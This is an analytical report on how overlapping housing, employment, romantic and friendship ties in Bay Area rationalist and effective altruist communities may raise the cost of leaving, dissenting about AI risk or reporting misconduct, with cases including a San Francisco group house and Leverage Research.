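# Overlapping Housing, Work, Romantic and Friendship Ties in Bay Area Rationalist and Effective Altruist Networks

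## The communities, their organizations and the meaning of a multiplex tie

The rationalists and effective altruists are two social movements with members in many countries and a large presence in the San Francisco Bay Area, especially in Berkeley and San Francisco. Together with researchers working on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), they form a network in which many people share employers, houses, friends, romantic partners and sources of money. Since 2021, former members, current members and journalists have argued over whether this overlap makes it hard to leave the network, or to contradict its view of AI while staying in it.

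### How the groups began and met

The rationalist community grew around Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wrote several hundred short essays on probability, bias and clear thinking between 2006 and 2009, known as the Sequences. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a forum for people who wanted to practice what the essays taught, and some of its users began to meet and then to live together. Ozy Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), names Benton House as the first rationalist group house, which its founders intended as a way to recruit talented young rationalists. Mike Blume, who was lonely and unemployed when he moved in, told Brennan about getting up each morning believing that the future depended on learning to program. Blume now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities, which Brennan calls a common career for a rationalist.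 Brennan also writes that Yudkowsky has stayed out of community building from Benton House onward.

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good, began outside the Bay Area. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that two former hedge-fund analysts founded in New York, moved to San Francisco in 2013. Both organizations initially focused on world poverty. A decade later TIME described a network of think tanks, nonprofits and wealthy donors that gave away hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with at least 371 active chapters in more than 40 countries.

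The two movements mixed early. In an early survey, effective altruists' three most common answers about what had drawn them further in were LessWrong, GiveWell and personal contact, and more of them lived in the Bay Area than in London or Oxford. Many effective altruists came to accept the rationalists' long-standing argument that preventing human extinction may do more good than almost anything else, and that AI is among the most likely causes of extinction.

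That argument helped create the third group, AI safety researchers, who belong to an occupation more than a movement. In the 2000s very few people did such work for a living. Universities and AI companies began hiring for it in the mid-2010s, and rationalists and effective altruists took many of the jobs, alongside people with no tie to either movement. The overlap in membership is large but far from complete. In a voluntary 2024 census of LessWrong users, 26% of respondents considered themselves effective altruists and another 31% "sorta" did. When respondents were asked about belonging to the AI alignment community, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, the figures were 24% and 29%.

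### The shared AI risk view

Many people in all three groups believe that advanced AI may arrive soon and that it could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. A person can hold one belief without the other, for example by expecting AI to match human experts safely within a few years, or by expecting a catastrophe in fifty years. Brennan writes that many rationalists hold strong forms of both beliefs, thinking that artificial general intelligence will come very soon and that its development will end in extinction unless people make a heroic effort to prevent it.

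Opinion within the communities varies more than that summary suggests. In the 2023 LessWrong census, the median respondent expected AI to do the intellectual work of human experts by 2030, but a quarter gave 2035 or later. In their movement's 2024 survey, effective altruists ranked AI risk alongside global health and poverty at the top of their priorities. Concern about AI also extends beyond California. *EA Survey 2024*, Jamie Elsey and David Moss's analysis of that survey for Rethink Priorities, reports that respondents in Britain gave AI risk a relatively higher priority than those in the United States.

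### The organizations

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For most of its history MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit, did mathematical research on how to make a superhuman AI safe. It now works mainly to persuade governments and the public that nobody should build one yet. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) grew out of MIRI in 2012, and the two shared an office for years. CFAR develops lessons in how to think more rationally and teaches them at workshops.

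Lightcone Infrastructure is a small nonprofit that hosts the LessWrong forum, the main place where rationalists write to each other. It also runs one of their main meeting places, Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley where effective altruists and AI researchers also hold events.

Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research, an independent research organization, in 2011. It drew its staff from the same circles as MIRI and CFAR, and they worked in small groups on projects that ranged from a general theory of psychology to a cryptocurrency. They also lived together, at first to save money, and Brennan reports that they typically socialized and dated within the organization. Former staff say that some research groups stayed more or less ordinary workplaces to the end, while in others people harmed one another. The original Leverage broke up in 2019, though an organization of that name still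 exists.

On the effective altruist side, the Centre for Effective Altruism is an Oxford charity that works to grow and maintain the movement. It employs Julia Wise, whose work includes receiving complaints about members' conduct. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and has been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work.

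### What a multiplex tie is

Sociologists call a relationship between two people multiplex when it has several strands, such as work, housing and friendship. Two nurses who work on the same ward, rent a flat together and spend their weekends with the same friends have a multiplex tie with three strands. A quarrel over night shifts would also affect their life at home.

The different ties between two people can form at different times. The anonymous post *polyamory and dating in the ea community*, by a polyamorous woman in the Bay Area, warns effective altruists that people in the movement change roles quickly, so someone they date today may be their employer or grantmaker within a few years. Polyamory, the practice of having more than one romantic relationship with everyone's consent, also creates indirect ties, because a colleague may be a partner's partner. The author and her partner agreed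 not to date anyone the other works with closely.

Such ties also exist between writers and their sources. Brennan is a rationalist, and the people interviewed for the 2025 article included former partners, former clients and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. Brennan discloses this and says that these ties brought a degree of honesty that outsiders rarely get. Brennan also has to go on living among the people described, and much of the first-hand testimony about these communities comes from writers in the same position.

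A dense web of multiplex ties could raise the price of three different acts.

Leaving can be partial or complete. A researcher may resign from a nonprofit but keep the same housemates, or move to another city and give up the job, house and daily company of friends within a month. The loss from leaving is whatever the person can't replace elsewhere, so it is small for a programmer with outside job offers and old friends nearby, and large for a newcomer whose rent and social life both depend on the group.

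Dissenting means openly contradicting a shared belief while remaining in the community, for example by telling colleagues who expect transformative AI within five years that it is decades away. The dissenter might lose standing or a grant, or might lose nothing. Both movements prize argument, and Brennan writes that Yudkowsky surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 36% of those who answered said they were very comfortable speaking the truth against social pressure, and 14% said they were not at all comfortable. These answers are self-assessments, and the census organizer openly doubted them.

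Reporting misconduct means accusing a particular person, who may be somebody's housemate, manager or partner. People who hear the report must decide whom to believe and what to do, which they don't have to do when someone disagrees with them about AI timelines. Most of what TIME reported concerns such accusations. A woman who loses friends after reporting harassment has suffered a serious loss, but her experience is not direct evidence of what happens to people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe.

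### How common the overlap is

Wise told TIME that effective altruism has no membership roster, and neither do the rationalists. In a 2023 investigation, Bloomberg put the Bay Area subculture at "hundreds or thousands" of members, and a range that wide is probably justified.

In the 2024 survey, 5.7% of respondents lived in the Bay Area, compared with 6.7% in London, 3.8% in Washington and 3.3% in New York. Most lived outside the major hubs. The Bay Area's share was higher in earlier surveys, but Elsey and Moss caution against reading the change as a decline, since a hub's share depends partly on how hard local organizers push people to respond. They also found that few Bay Area respondents belonged to a local EA group. One explanation they offer is that people in long-established communities stay involved without joining groups. If so, membership lists would miss much of the social life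 this report covers.

For rationalists the best source is the LessWrong census. A volunteer who works on rationalist meetups, and not for the forum, runs it. In the 2024 edition, which drew 279 responses, people reported the following:

| Answer in the 2024 LessWrong census | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|
| Lives with roommates | 19.0% |
| Has found a job or an employee through the community | 12.7% |
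| Has had a romantic relationship with someone met through the community | 9.0% |
| Attends LessWrong meetups regularly | 16.4% |
| Prefers polyamory | 20.4% |
| Has more than one partner at present | 5.6% |

By these figures, most LessWrong users have no ties of this kind, since 81% had never found work or an employee through the community and 65% did not attend meetups. But the respondents are readers of a website, and half of them live outside the United States. In 2023, 82% said they had never visited the in-person community in California, and just 27 people said they had spent a few years in it. Worldwide averages can therefore be low while rates in Berkeley are several times higher. Respondents are also volunteers, their number halved between 2023 and 2024, and people who have cut ties with the community are unlikely to fill in its census.

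The closest measure of friendship in the data is a 2023 question about whether physical contact with the community was otherwise part of everyday life. Twelve percent said "all the time" and 15% "sometimes". The housing figure is also indirect, because respondents with roommates did not have to say whether those roommates were rationalists.

Estimates of polyamory differ mainly because they describe different populations. The essay *polyamory is rational* (2019) compared a figure of about 5% for non-monogamy among Americans with the 17% of American respondents to the 2014 LessWrong census who preferred polyamory. The preference was about as common in 2023 (17%) and 2024 (20%), though only about one respondent in eighteen had more than one partner in 2024. For effective altruists, TIME found no current data in 2023 and quoted one former EA data scientist's guess of about 30%. *polyamory and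 dating in the ea community* says that most effective altruists are not polyamorous and repeats a secondhand estimate that perhaps 60% of those in the Bay Area are. It also says, based on personal experience of several hubs, that the rate is higher in the Bay Area than elsewhere, which is plausible, but nobody has counted.

No published survey measures the share of people whose colleagues, housemates, partners and friends are the same people. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2024* series covers demographics, how people get involved, priorities among causes, community information and geography, but has no post devoted to housing, romantic relationships or the combination of the two with work. Respondents to the LessWrong census answer questions about home, work and romance, so an analyst could in principle count those with ties in two or three of these areas. However, so few respondents come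 from the California community that the result would rest on a couple of dozen people. *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) announced a further round, which stayed open into January 2026. The organizer had cut some questions beforehand because the form had grown too long.

What is known about the overlap therefore comes mostly from people who described their own lives, and from reporters who interviewed them. The main accounts appeared within two years:

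- October 2021: Zoe Curzi, a former employee of Leverage Research, published an essay about her time there.
- October 2021: Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, posted an account of her experience at and around MIRI and CFAR on LessWrong, where other people who had worked at the two organizations disputed parts of it.
- November 2022: Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who had moved to San Francisco and volunteered at EA conferences, argued on the movement's online forum that its culture was hostile to women. Some commenters rejected the argument, one of them as bigoted against polyamorous people, and she later removed the post.
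- February 2023: TIME published an investigation of sexual misconduct in effective altruism, based on more than 30 interviews. Wise acknowledged reports of harassment but questioned whether the movement itself was responsible.
- March 2023: Bloomberg published its investigation of the Bay Area subculture around AI risk.
- September 2023: Ben Pace, who works at Lightcone, published former employees' complaints about Nonlinear, a small AI safety organization whose staff had lived and traveled together. Nonlinear disputed the complaints in a long reply that December.

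## How stacked ties change the price of leaving or disagreeing

The idea that overlapping relationships give people more to lose in a quarrel comes from the anthropologist Max Gluckman, who observed and recorded court cases among the Barotse of the upper Zambezi, in present-day Zambia. Villagers there farmed, herded, raised children and worshipped with the same few relatives. Gluckman explained in *Natural Justice in Africa* (1964) that a man who let down his brother could therefore upset the harvest, and a dispute over a cow could break up the whole group. He called such relationships multiplex and contrasted them with single-purpose ties, like the one between a shopper and a cashier, which are far more common in a large city.

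In one of his cases, three brothers had moved out of their uncle's village, built homes nearby and sued to keep working their old gardens. They said the trouble started when the uncle's son seduced one brother's wife and failed to pay the damages a court had awarded, and that when they complained, the uncle told them to get out. The son admitted the adultery but denied that anyone had driven the brothers away. Under Barotse law a man who leaves a village loses his right to its land, so an injury to one brother's marriage had put all three brothers' livelihoods at risk.

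Lois Verbrugge's *Multiplexity in Adult Friendships* (1979) applied the idea to modern friends who are also relatives, neighbors or co-workers. Such overlap does not always have the effect Gluckman described, since two colleagues who are friends may stay friends after one resigns. Craig Calhoun's *Individuality and Society*, a thesis chapter about the Tallensi of northern Ghana, added the condition that the ties must vary together, as they do among the Tallensi, where being someone's kinsman already implies working with him. Gluckman thought that modern societies contain "pockets" of people whose conduct in one role directly affects their other roles. Parts of the Bay Area network may be such pockets, but showing this would require evidence that a change in one tie affects the others, not just a count of ties.

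The review *Multiplex exchange relations* (2010) concluded that surprisingly little was known about whether overlapping ties strengthen or weaken a relationship. This is partly because researchers usually record a person named as both relative and friend only as family, which, as *The framily plan* (2017) points out, discards the overlap before anyone can study it. Research on young companies is more definite. In *Levels of multiplexity*, Bliemel et al. (2015) describe how a supplier that also provides advice or credit becomes more valuable to an entrepreneur, and how the two come to depend on each other more. Past a certain point, it is more efficient for the entrepreneur to look elsewhere. People in a group house may similarly add ties because a trusted friend makes a convenient colleague, and they may not notice the growing dependence.

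### Four ways that overlap can raise the price

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between exit, in which a dissatisfied member leaves, and voice, in which the member complains or argues from inside. Looking back on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the 1970 book that introduced these terms, he wrote that he had considered exit generally costless unless a person felt loyalty, while voice takes time, effort and sometimes money. That description fits a customer changing coffee brands much better than it fits someone whose landlord, manager and closest friends all belong to one community. Leaving is then hard even for a person who has no loyalty left, which may be why one writer from the Bay Area described feeling "locked in". At least four separate mechanisms could make leaving hard, and each needs its own evidence.

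**A quarrel in one relationship can strain the others.** If two researchers share a project and a kitchen, an argument over credit for a paper continues at home, and their mutual friends may feel they have to choose a side. Disagreement about AI is harder to explain this way. Gluckman's litigants had broken obligations to one another, but a person who thinks human-level AI is forty years away has broken none, so something else has to make the opinion offensive. *Acceptable Discourse*, an economic model of social pressure, offers one possible explanation. Listeners treat opinions as evidence of a speaker's values, so people care which opinions others hear them express. Colleagues who fear that everyone may die could decide that a skeptic doesn't care enough about the danger. They could also decide that the skeptic is an honest person who reads the evidence differently, which is a good reputation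 to have in a community that prizes argument.

**Contacts who know each other share news.** Coleman (1988), in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, called a network closed when a person's contacts also know one another. In an open network, a tenant who cheats a landlord upsets only the landlord, but in a closed one the landlord can compare notes with the tenant's employer and friends and act with them. Coleman argued that this is how groups enforce obligations and sustain norms. His example was the wholesale diamond trade in New York, where merchants let each other take away bags of valuable stones to inspect in private. Anyone who swapped a stone would lose family, religious and community ties as well as business. Richman, in *Community Enforcement of Informal Contracts*, adds that private arbitration in the trade spreads word of merchants' past dealings. Many of the trade's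 cutters and brokers are ultra-Orthodox Jews who value their place in the community as highly as material wealth, so they are unlikely to steal the stones.

Closure, the extent to which a person's contacts know one another, is different from multiplexity, the overlap of several kinds of tie between the same two people. Someone can share a job, a bed and a lease with one person who knows nobody else in the network, or have a single-purpose tie to each of fifty people who constantly gossip with one another. Members of closed networks also enforce whatever norms the group has. Portes (1998) observed in *Social Capital* that in a village where everybody knows everybody, the corner shop gives credit and children can play safely in the street, but neighbors supervise one another closely and independent-minded young people tend to leave. Where the norm is to say what one thinks, gossip could hurt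 a person who hid a doubt more than one who voiced it.

**Losing a job can also mean losing support.** Someone fired from an ordinary company goes home to the same apartment and can complain to friends who have never met the manager and may know of an opening. If the apartment came with the job and the friends still work there, the person has to find a new home, income and companionship all at once, with fewer people to help. A programmer in a big city may soon find another salary and another room, so the main loss is a partner or a ten-year friendship, which is harder to replace.

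Groups can also make the outside world less attractive to their members. In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, Iannaccone (1992) asked why religious groups with strange and burdensome demands survive when people could join easier ones. He modeled such a group as a club in which each member benefits from the others' participation, as a singer in a choir does, so half-hearted members make the club worse for everyone. A rule that makes life outside harder, such as conspicuous dress, deters the half-hearted from joining. It also leads those who join to put more time into the group, because their alternatives are less appealing. A group of perfectly rational people could benefit from such a rule, and Iannaccone extended the argument to communes and work groups.

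An experiment reproduced part of this without religion. Its designers described it in a 2013 article for Oxford University Press. Players divided money between a private account and a group account. The experimenters multiplied contributions to the group account, so players earned the most together if everyone gave, but each player did best by keeping their own money and sharing in what others gave. Players could also choose which kind of group to join, and in "high sacrifice" groups each dollar they kept paid only 55 cents. Free riders tended to avoid those groups, while players who accepted the lower rate had less reason to keep their money.

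In the Bay Area, years spent on a specialty that few other employers want could work similarly, as could effective altruists' pledge to give away a tenth of their income. The parallel is loose because the pledge is voluntary and people with AI safety skills can also find work at universities and AI companies. Iannaccone's model also complicates research on the network. If demanding groups attract the committed and put off everyone else, the people with the most ties will tend to hold the shared AI risk view most firmly, even if none of them feels any pressure.

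**People silence themselves.** In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran studied how people hide their real opinions. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definitions, under which preference falsification means choosing to convey a preference that differs from the one a person would express without social pressure. In Kuran's theory, a speaker weighs the likely effect on what the group does, other people's reactions, and the satisfaction of having been honest. Stacked ties mainly make other people's reactions matter more, because those who might react badly also provide more of what the speaker needs, such as housing, work and friendship.

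People can agree without hiding their views. Rasmusen (1998), reviewing Kuran's book, describes a party in a Korean restaurant that lets one person choose the dishes. The other diners assume that person knows the food and have no secret order in mind. Someone who trusts a colleague and adopts their AI timelines without checking the reasons is deferring in the same way, and would give the same answer in an anonymous poll. Shared houses and workplaces could encourage both deference and falsification, but only falsification involves fear of the consequences of dissent.

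### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a researcher has four supports: a job, a home, a partner and a circle of friends. If she tells her colleagues that she no longer expects AI to cause a catastrophe, she has a 20% chance of losing each one. Losing *k* of them does her *k*² units of harm, so one loss does 1 unit, two do 4, three do 9 and all four do 16. The number of losses is squared because each further loss hurts more when fewer supports remain to soften it.

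If a woman's employer, landlord, partner and friends don't know one another, each reacts separately when she leaves or disagrees, but if they are connected, she keeps or loses all their support together.

| Supports lost | Cost | Chance if independent | Chance if all stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40.96% | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 40.96% | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 15.36% | 0% |
| 3 | 9 | 2.56% | 0% |
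| 4 | 16 | 0.16% | 20% |

With four supports that each carry a 20% risk, the expected number of losses is 0.8 whether the supports are independent or linked. Weighting each possible harm by its probability gives an expected harm of 1.28 for the independent supports and 3.2 for the linked ones, two and a half times as much. The chance of losing all four rises from 0.16% to 20% when the supports are linked.

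Yet the researcher with linked supports has only a 20% chance of losing any of them, compared with 59% if they were independent. A reporter who asked a hundred people in each situation whether they had lost anything by speaking out would hear far more complaints from those with independent supports, though most of those complaining would have lost only one.

Real situations fall between the two versions. If *r* is the correlation between any two of the losses, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when they always happen together, the expected harm is 1.28 + 1.92*r*. When *r* is 0.5, this is 2.24. Having a housemate who works elsewhere or a partner with no interest in AI lowers *r*.

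The result depends on the squaring. If every loss did the same harm however many others came with it, the expected harm would be 0.8 in both versions, and overlap would make no difference. If the first loss did all the harm, linked supports would be safer, with an expected harm of 0.2 against 0.59. The squared version seems closer to the truth for money and shelter, because people who lose an income commonly lean on a partner's salary or a friend's spare room. It is less obvious for grief or embarrassment, and a person with large savings can still rely on them after a quarrel.

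### Expected and actual cost

The researcher decides whether to speak based on the risk she perceives. Suppose she believes she has a 20% chance of losing all four supports together, when the true chance is 5%. She then perceives an expected loss of 3.2, while her actual expected loss is 0.8. If being honest is worth 2 to her on the same scale, she stays silent when she would have done better to speak.

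Such a mistake can last a long time because a person who says nothing never finds out how colleagues would have reacted. Her silence also looks like agreement to other doubters, who may conclude that they are more alone than they are. Dramatic stories about dissenters who lost everything spread more easily than stories in which nothing happened. Kuran argued that opinion held in place this way can shift suddenly, because the first few people to speak make it easier for others to follow.

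People can also underestimate the consequences of dissent. Those who dissent most openly may have the strongest reputations, the most savings or the fewest ties, and a newcomer who copies a famous skeptic may be treated less patiently. Mild treatment of prominent critics is therefore weak evidence of how a junior employee who rents a room from a colleague would be treated for dissenting.

First-person accounts need to be sorted by whether they show expected or actual consequences. "I was afraid to say it" is evidence of what someone expected, even if every colleague honestly replies that no one would have minded. If someone writes "I said it, and a month later I had to move out," that is evidence of an actual consequence, provided that speaking up led to the move. People accused of enforcing conformity usually respond about actual consequences, so both sides can be telling the truth.

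Having a lot to lose by leaving also deters dissent only to the extent that dissent might lead to leaving. In the example, someone who loses all four supports loses 16, but if speaking out has a 1% chance of causing this, the expected loss is just 0.16. So members could find it quite easy to disagree within a community that is very hard to leave.

### Why the same ties can make a group slower to punish

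Everyone in the Barotse village depended on everyone else, and the judges took that as a reason to repair relationships. In the brothers' case, one judge asked the uncle whether he wanted his nephews back. He said he did, and they said they wanted to return. The court used the law of residence to help reconcile them, ruling that the nephews would lose their gardens unless they moved home. The judges also lectured the uncle for favoring his son, the son for his adultery and arrogance, and the nephews for their stinginess toward the man who had raised them. They warned them all that any new quarrel would bring a fine.

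Multiplex ties could protect a dissenter in Berkeley in much the same way. A manager who wants to dismiss someone over their opinions about AI will hesitate longer if that person is also a housemate and the closest friend of the manager's partner, because the dismissal would hurt the manager too. In the worked example, linked supports are worse only because the risk stays at 20%. If reluctance to break so many ties lowered the risk of losing everything to under 8%, the expected loss would fall below the 1.28 that a person with independent supports faces.

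When leaving is hard, people may also be more likely to speak up. Someone who can't easily leave a community has a strong reason to try to improve it, whereas a customer who dislikes a product can just buy another. But Hirschman argued that a complaint carries more force when the member might otherwise leave, and a group has little to fear from that threat if its members would find leaving very hard.

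The Barotse reconciliations also relied on judges who could enforce them, which the Bay Area networks lack. In another case that Gluckman recorded, a headman demanded that two of his sisters and their sons either move to his village or stop using its fish dams, even though the village had more fishing sites than it needed. The head of the court confirmed that the dams belonged to the headmanship, but said the court would dismiss the headman and appoint a more generous one if he did not let his relatives fish. Among the Pokot of East Africa, who had no judges able to enforce a decision, two clans stayed hostile for more than sixty years after a killing, even though the killer's clan had paid full compensation.

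Nobody in the Bay Area network has the Barotse court's combined power over homes, livelihoods and personal disputes. Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism can hear complaints, but group houses choose their own tenants and employers hire their own staff. American courts can settle a dispute over rent or wages, but they can't order former friends to make peace. Without a trusted third party, people may avoid a confrontation for years and then break off every tie at once.

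Reluctance to punish also protects people who deserve punishment. In the brothers' case, the husband was to go back to living beside the man who had seduced his wife, and would be fined if he quarreled again. A community's wish to keep the peace helps someone who only doubts a forecast about AI, but when someone reports harassment, it may protect the person she accused.

### What one would observe

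If stacked ties make dissent harder, people with many ties inside the network will contradict the shared view of AI risk less often than equally doubtful people who have outside jobs, homes and friends. Matching people on doubt is difficult, but it is necessary because believers are more likely to seek community jobs and rooms in the first place, and a group's average opinion can shift just because doubters leave.

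Following the same person through a change of circumstances avoids much of this problem. Suppose a researcher keeps quiet for years, moves to an unrelated company, and soon publishes doubts that her old private messages show she already held. That sequence would support the theory, especially if she had avoided the subject at work and at home. If the doubts first appeared after she moved, her new colleagues may have changed her mind.

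Falsification, unlike deference, should also leave a gap between what people say under their own names and what they say anonymously, and the gap should be wider among people with more ties. Where people share housing and work, losses should also come in clusters. For example, a dispute about AI at the office might lead within months to a lost room, fewer invitations and a breakup. People with savings or friends elsewhere should leave sooner than equally unhappy colleagues without them, and recover faster.

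If the theory is wrong about these communities, doubters will speak up about as often whatever their living arrangements, and anonymous answers will match signed ones. People who contradict the shared view will keep their rooms, jobs and partners, and people who resign will lose little besides their salary. If anonymous and signed opinions differ widely but open dissenters come to no harm, that would suggest people overestimate the penalty for dissent.

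All of this is hard to judge from so few cases. Even if every dissenter had the full 20% risk of losing everything, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of five dissenters would.

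## Shared houses and jobs that come with a room

In a typical group house, one or two people sign the lease and owe the landlord the full rent, and everyone else pays them for a room. When a room comes free, the leaseholders choose the next resident, on their own or after asking the other residents, and often pick a friend or a friend of a friend. The San Francisco house that TIME described in 2023 had a roughly similar arrangement, in which two co-leaders, a man and a woman, signed the lease, handled the rent and organized moves in and out.

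High rents are a large part of the appeal of sharing a house. The people in that house had moved in together partly for this reason, and Brennan writes that some members of the rationalist groups that went wrong could barely afford a place to sleep. As an invented example, suppose six people split a rent of $9,000 a month, so that each pays $1,500. If one of them leaves, the other five must each pay another $300 a month until somebody new moves in, and the leaseholders have to cover whatever the others can't. Everyone in the house therefore has a financial reason to avoid quarrels or patch them up.

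After a falling-out, a resident named on the lease can usually stay, while one who rents from a housemate depends more on that housemate's goodwill. California law generally entitles even a subtenant with no written contract to some notice, but few people want to spend the notice period living with someone who has asked them to leave. A resident who moves out also loses the low rent, the company at dinner and, if the house hosts community events, an easy way to hear about jobs. Moving out does not affect their salary if their employer has no connection with the house.

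### Benton House

Living together can also make people more able to leave. Brennan counts Benton House among the demanding groups that turned out basically functional. When Brennan asked people from such groups about daily life, one recalled learning to drive, getting a first programming job and playing a rationalist version of *Family Feud*. Another had once scrambled about thirty eggs in a wok, written LessWrong posts and helped someone immigrate.

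Mike Blume, who arrived at Benton House without a job, told Brennan that his mood and his ability to get things done improved a great deal there. He also thought nobody could live at that intensity forever without burning out.

A house that helps an unemployed newcomer get a driver's license and a programming job makes that person less dependent on the house, since both are just as useful after moving out. An unemployed newcomer may have nowhere else to go, but a working programmer can rent a room across town. Brennan makes a similar distinction between groups whose members write code, publish papers or build things, which tend to do well, and groups whose members spend many hours discussing one another's psychology, which tend not to.

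The evidence about Benton House is thin and consists mostly of fond memories from people the arrangement suited. One of Brennan's interviewees believed the early community had helped struggling newcomers more than the later one did, because the first members, once established, preferred the company of other established people. Brennan was not sure this was true, and sees both a lot of support and a lot of failures in the community today.

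### The house in San Francisco

The house TIME described was a Victorian in a fashionable neighborhood, where AI researchers, rationalists who worked in tech and young women who had founded companies lived. About a third of the residents were effective altruists, and the house regularly hosted the movement's events, though it had no formal relationship with effective altruism.

In late 2021, an ex-girlfriend of the male co-leader, who says she met him at an EA conference, accused him of sexual misconduct. She took the accusation to the female co-leader, who says he had once climbed into her bed without her consent. The female co-leader told others in the house about the accusation and recommended that he step down. Both women say the other residents then turned on her. Both also said they had filed police reports. The San Francisco Police Department confirmed that it had received two reports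 but did not release them or say what it had done about them.

He denied both women's allegations. He told TIME that his ex-girlfriend first accused him of misconduct months after their four-year relationship had ended on bad terms. He said that he and the female co-leader often cuddled, and that she was using sexual allegations to keep control of the house.

The residents opened a shared document to work out what to do. One asked how a person could live with someone who had an "X% chance" of having done something horrible. Another replied that 1% to 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and estimated the chance of sharing a home with such a person at 27% to 96%.

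Those two percentages correspond to a group of 31 people who each have an independent 1% or 10% chance of having committed an assault, since 1 − 0.99³¹ is about 27% and 1 − 0.9³¹ is about 96%. They are the chances that at least one of the 31 has done so, before anyone makes an accusation. The residents instead had to judge how likely it was that one particular man had done what two women described, given their accounts and his reply. A high background rate can make an accusation seem less exceptional, but it is a poor reason to do nothing about one.

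The residents did not immediately expel him. An effective altruist in the house suggested bringing in Aurora Quinn-Elmore, a product manager known in the community for mediating cases of alleged sexual misconduct. She held two or three sessions by video call. The female co-leader recalls her saying that the worst possible outcome would be destroying the man's career, and that the women should never go to the police. The alleged victim who told her story in those sessions also felt that Quinn-Elmore had strongly urged her not to report it. Both women remember Quinn-Elmore casting doubt on them.

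Quinn-Elmore told TIME that her words had been misrepresented. She said she often advises against involving the police because the process can be unhelpful and traumatize people again. She said she believed all the women and denied that she had defended the accused men, though she conceded that she had not handled any of the situations perfectly.

In the end, she recommended that both co-leaders resign, but only the man did. He was the only one of the two accused of sexual misconduct. She had included the woman because other people had told her the woman was using the allegations to seize power in the house.

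The lease helps explain why the argument took this form. The two people who ran the house were the accused and one of his accusers, so any decision about his conduct also decided who would collect the rent and choose the next residents. A resident who sided with either of them could look self-interested. Someone who didn't live there could more easily have separated the two issues, for example by keeping both co-leaders in place, or suspending both, until someone had looked into the accusation.

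The two women describe a loss of trust and standing among housemates, which followed an accusation against a person, not a disagreement about AI. TIME does not report that anyone lost a room or a job.

### Leverage Research

Nothing in TIME's account suggests that anyone's salary depended on living in that house. At Geoff Anders's Leverage Research, work and home were much harder to separate. Lydia Laurenson's July 2026 history, *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, describes how the staff outgrew a large house in Oakland and moved to a four-story apartment building on Lake Merritt. Some new recruits slept in a room full of bunk beds called "The Barracks". Many members lived in buildings that Leverage's leaders controlled, and those from abroad had visas that depended on their jobs. Brennan adds that Leverage handled many researchers' meals, transport and mail, and that some felt helpless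 in the wider world after they left.

Brennan reports that all the researchers lived together, but *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous post from September 2021, says that perhaps half the members lived in the building and that Leverage did not require it.

James Dama told Laurenson that he moved across the country in 2017 to join Leverage's startup incubator and took a room in the building. The incubator soon fell apart, and he started working full-time in the psychology program, which he expected to be temporary. If he had resigned, he might have had to look for a job and a home at the same time, in a region where he had just arrived.

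The psychology program grew out of Anders's theory of the mind. Its main technique was "charting", in which a person diagrammed the beliefs and goals behind some unwanted behavior, often with a colleague's help, and tried to change them. Few members had professional training in psychology. Members later added "bodywork", a form of therapeutic touch, and some came to believe that harmful mental content, which a number of them called demons, could pass between people.

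Zoe Curzi's October 2021 essay, which prompted Jessica Taylor to compare MIRI with Leverage, was the first detailed public account of life at Leverage. Curzi wrote that she spent many months in "near constant terror at being mentally invaded", and that trainers did intimate psychological work with people they also lived with, funded or befriended. Under their ethics code, American psychologists should avoid a second relationship with a client if it could impair their judgment or harm the client. One reason is that a patient can't complain freely about their boss to a therapist who is that boss or the boss's housemate. Similarly, someone who confides in a trainer with influence over their funding may put that funding at risk by admitting doubts.

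*Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* similarly says that Leverage expected paid members to have charting sessions with a supervisory "trainer". A former member who replied to the post denied that anyone had to accept training from their own manager. Former colleagues of Curzi's told Laurenson that they supported Curzi, and some were grateful that she had broken the silence, but many thought she had described other people inaccurately. One member of her working group said many of the specifics were the opposite of what that member believed had happened.

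Other former members remember Leverage fondly. In the weeks after the anonymous post, one described kind, thoughtful colleagues who respected their wishes and boundaries, and called the intellectual environment the best of their life. The writer said the worst part was the hostility of effective altruists and rationalists outside Leverage, some of whom sent hate mail. The writer also knew at least two former employees who had had seriously bad experiences.

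Another found it odd to call Leverage demanding, since people there regularly complained of having too much freedom. This writer later acknowledged that others had fared much worse, and suggested that the difference was due to the writer's building an outside company and having mostly Bay Area friends with no connection to Leverage. The theory of exit cost would predict this difference, although people with outside friends may also differ in other ways from those without.

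Cathleen, who ran Leverage's operations and publishes under her first name, wrote a long defense of the project in December 2021. She believed its researchers had made important discoveries about the mind, but she also described how badly Leverage's break-up hurt people who had relied on it for their friends, livelihood, romantic prospects, reputation and life plans. Because she was defending Leverage, her list is some of the best evidence that these supports were linked.

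#### Objecting and leaving

According to Laurenson's history, Emily Crotteau, one of the most skilled practitioners of bodywork, called a meeting in July 2018 about its side effects, which by then included headaches and panic attacks. She recommended slowing the research down. Crotteau says that Anders then rebuked her for making others less willing to experiment. Anders says he thought she and her friends were trying to monopolize bodywork. Crotteau considered leaving but stayed, because she expected things to get worse and refused to abandon her colleagues. She had a college degree and had once had a place in a doctoral program, so she may have had other options, but her friendships kept her there.

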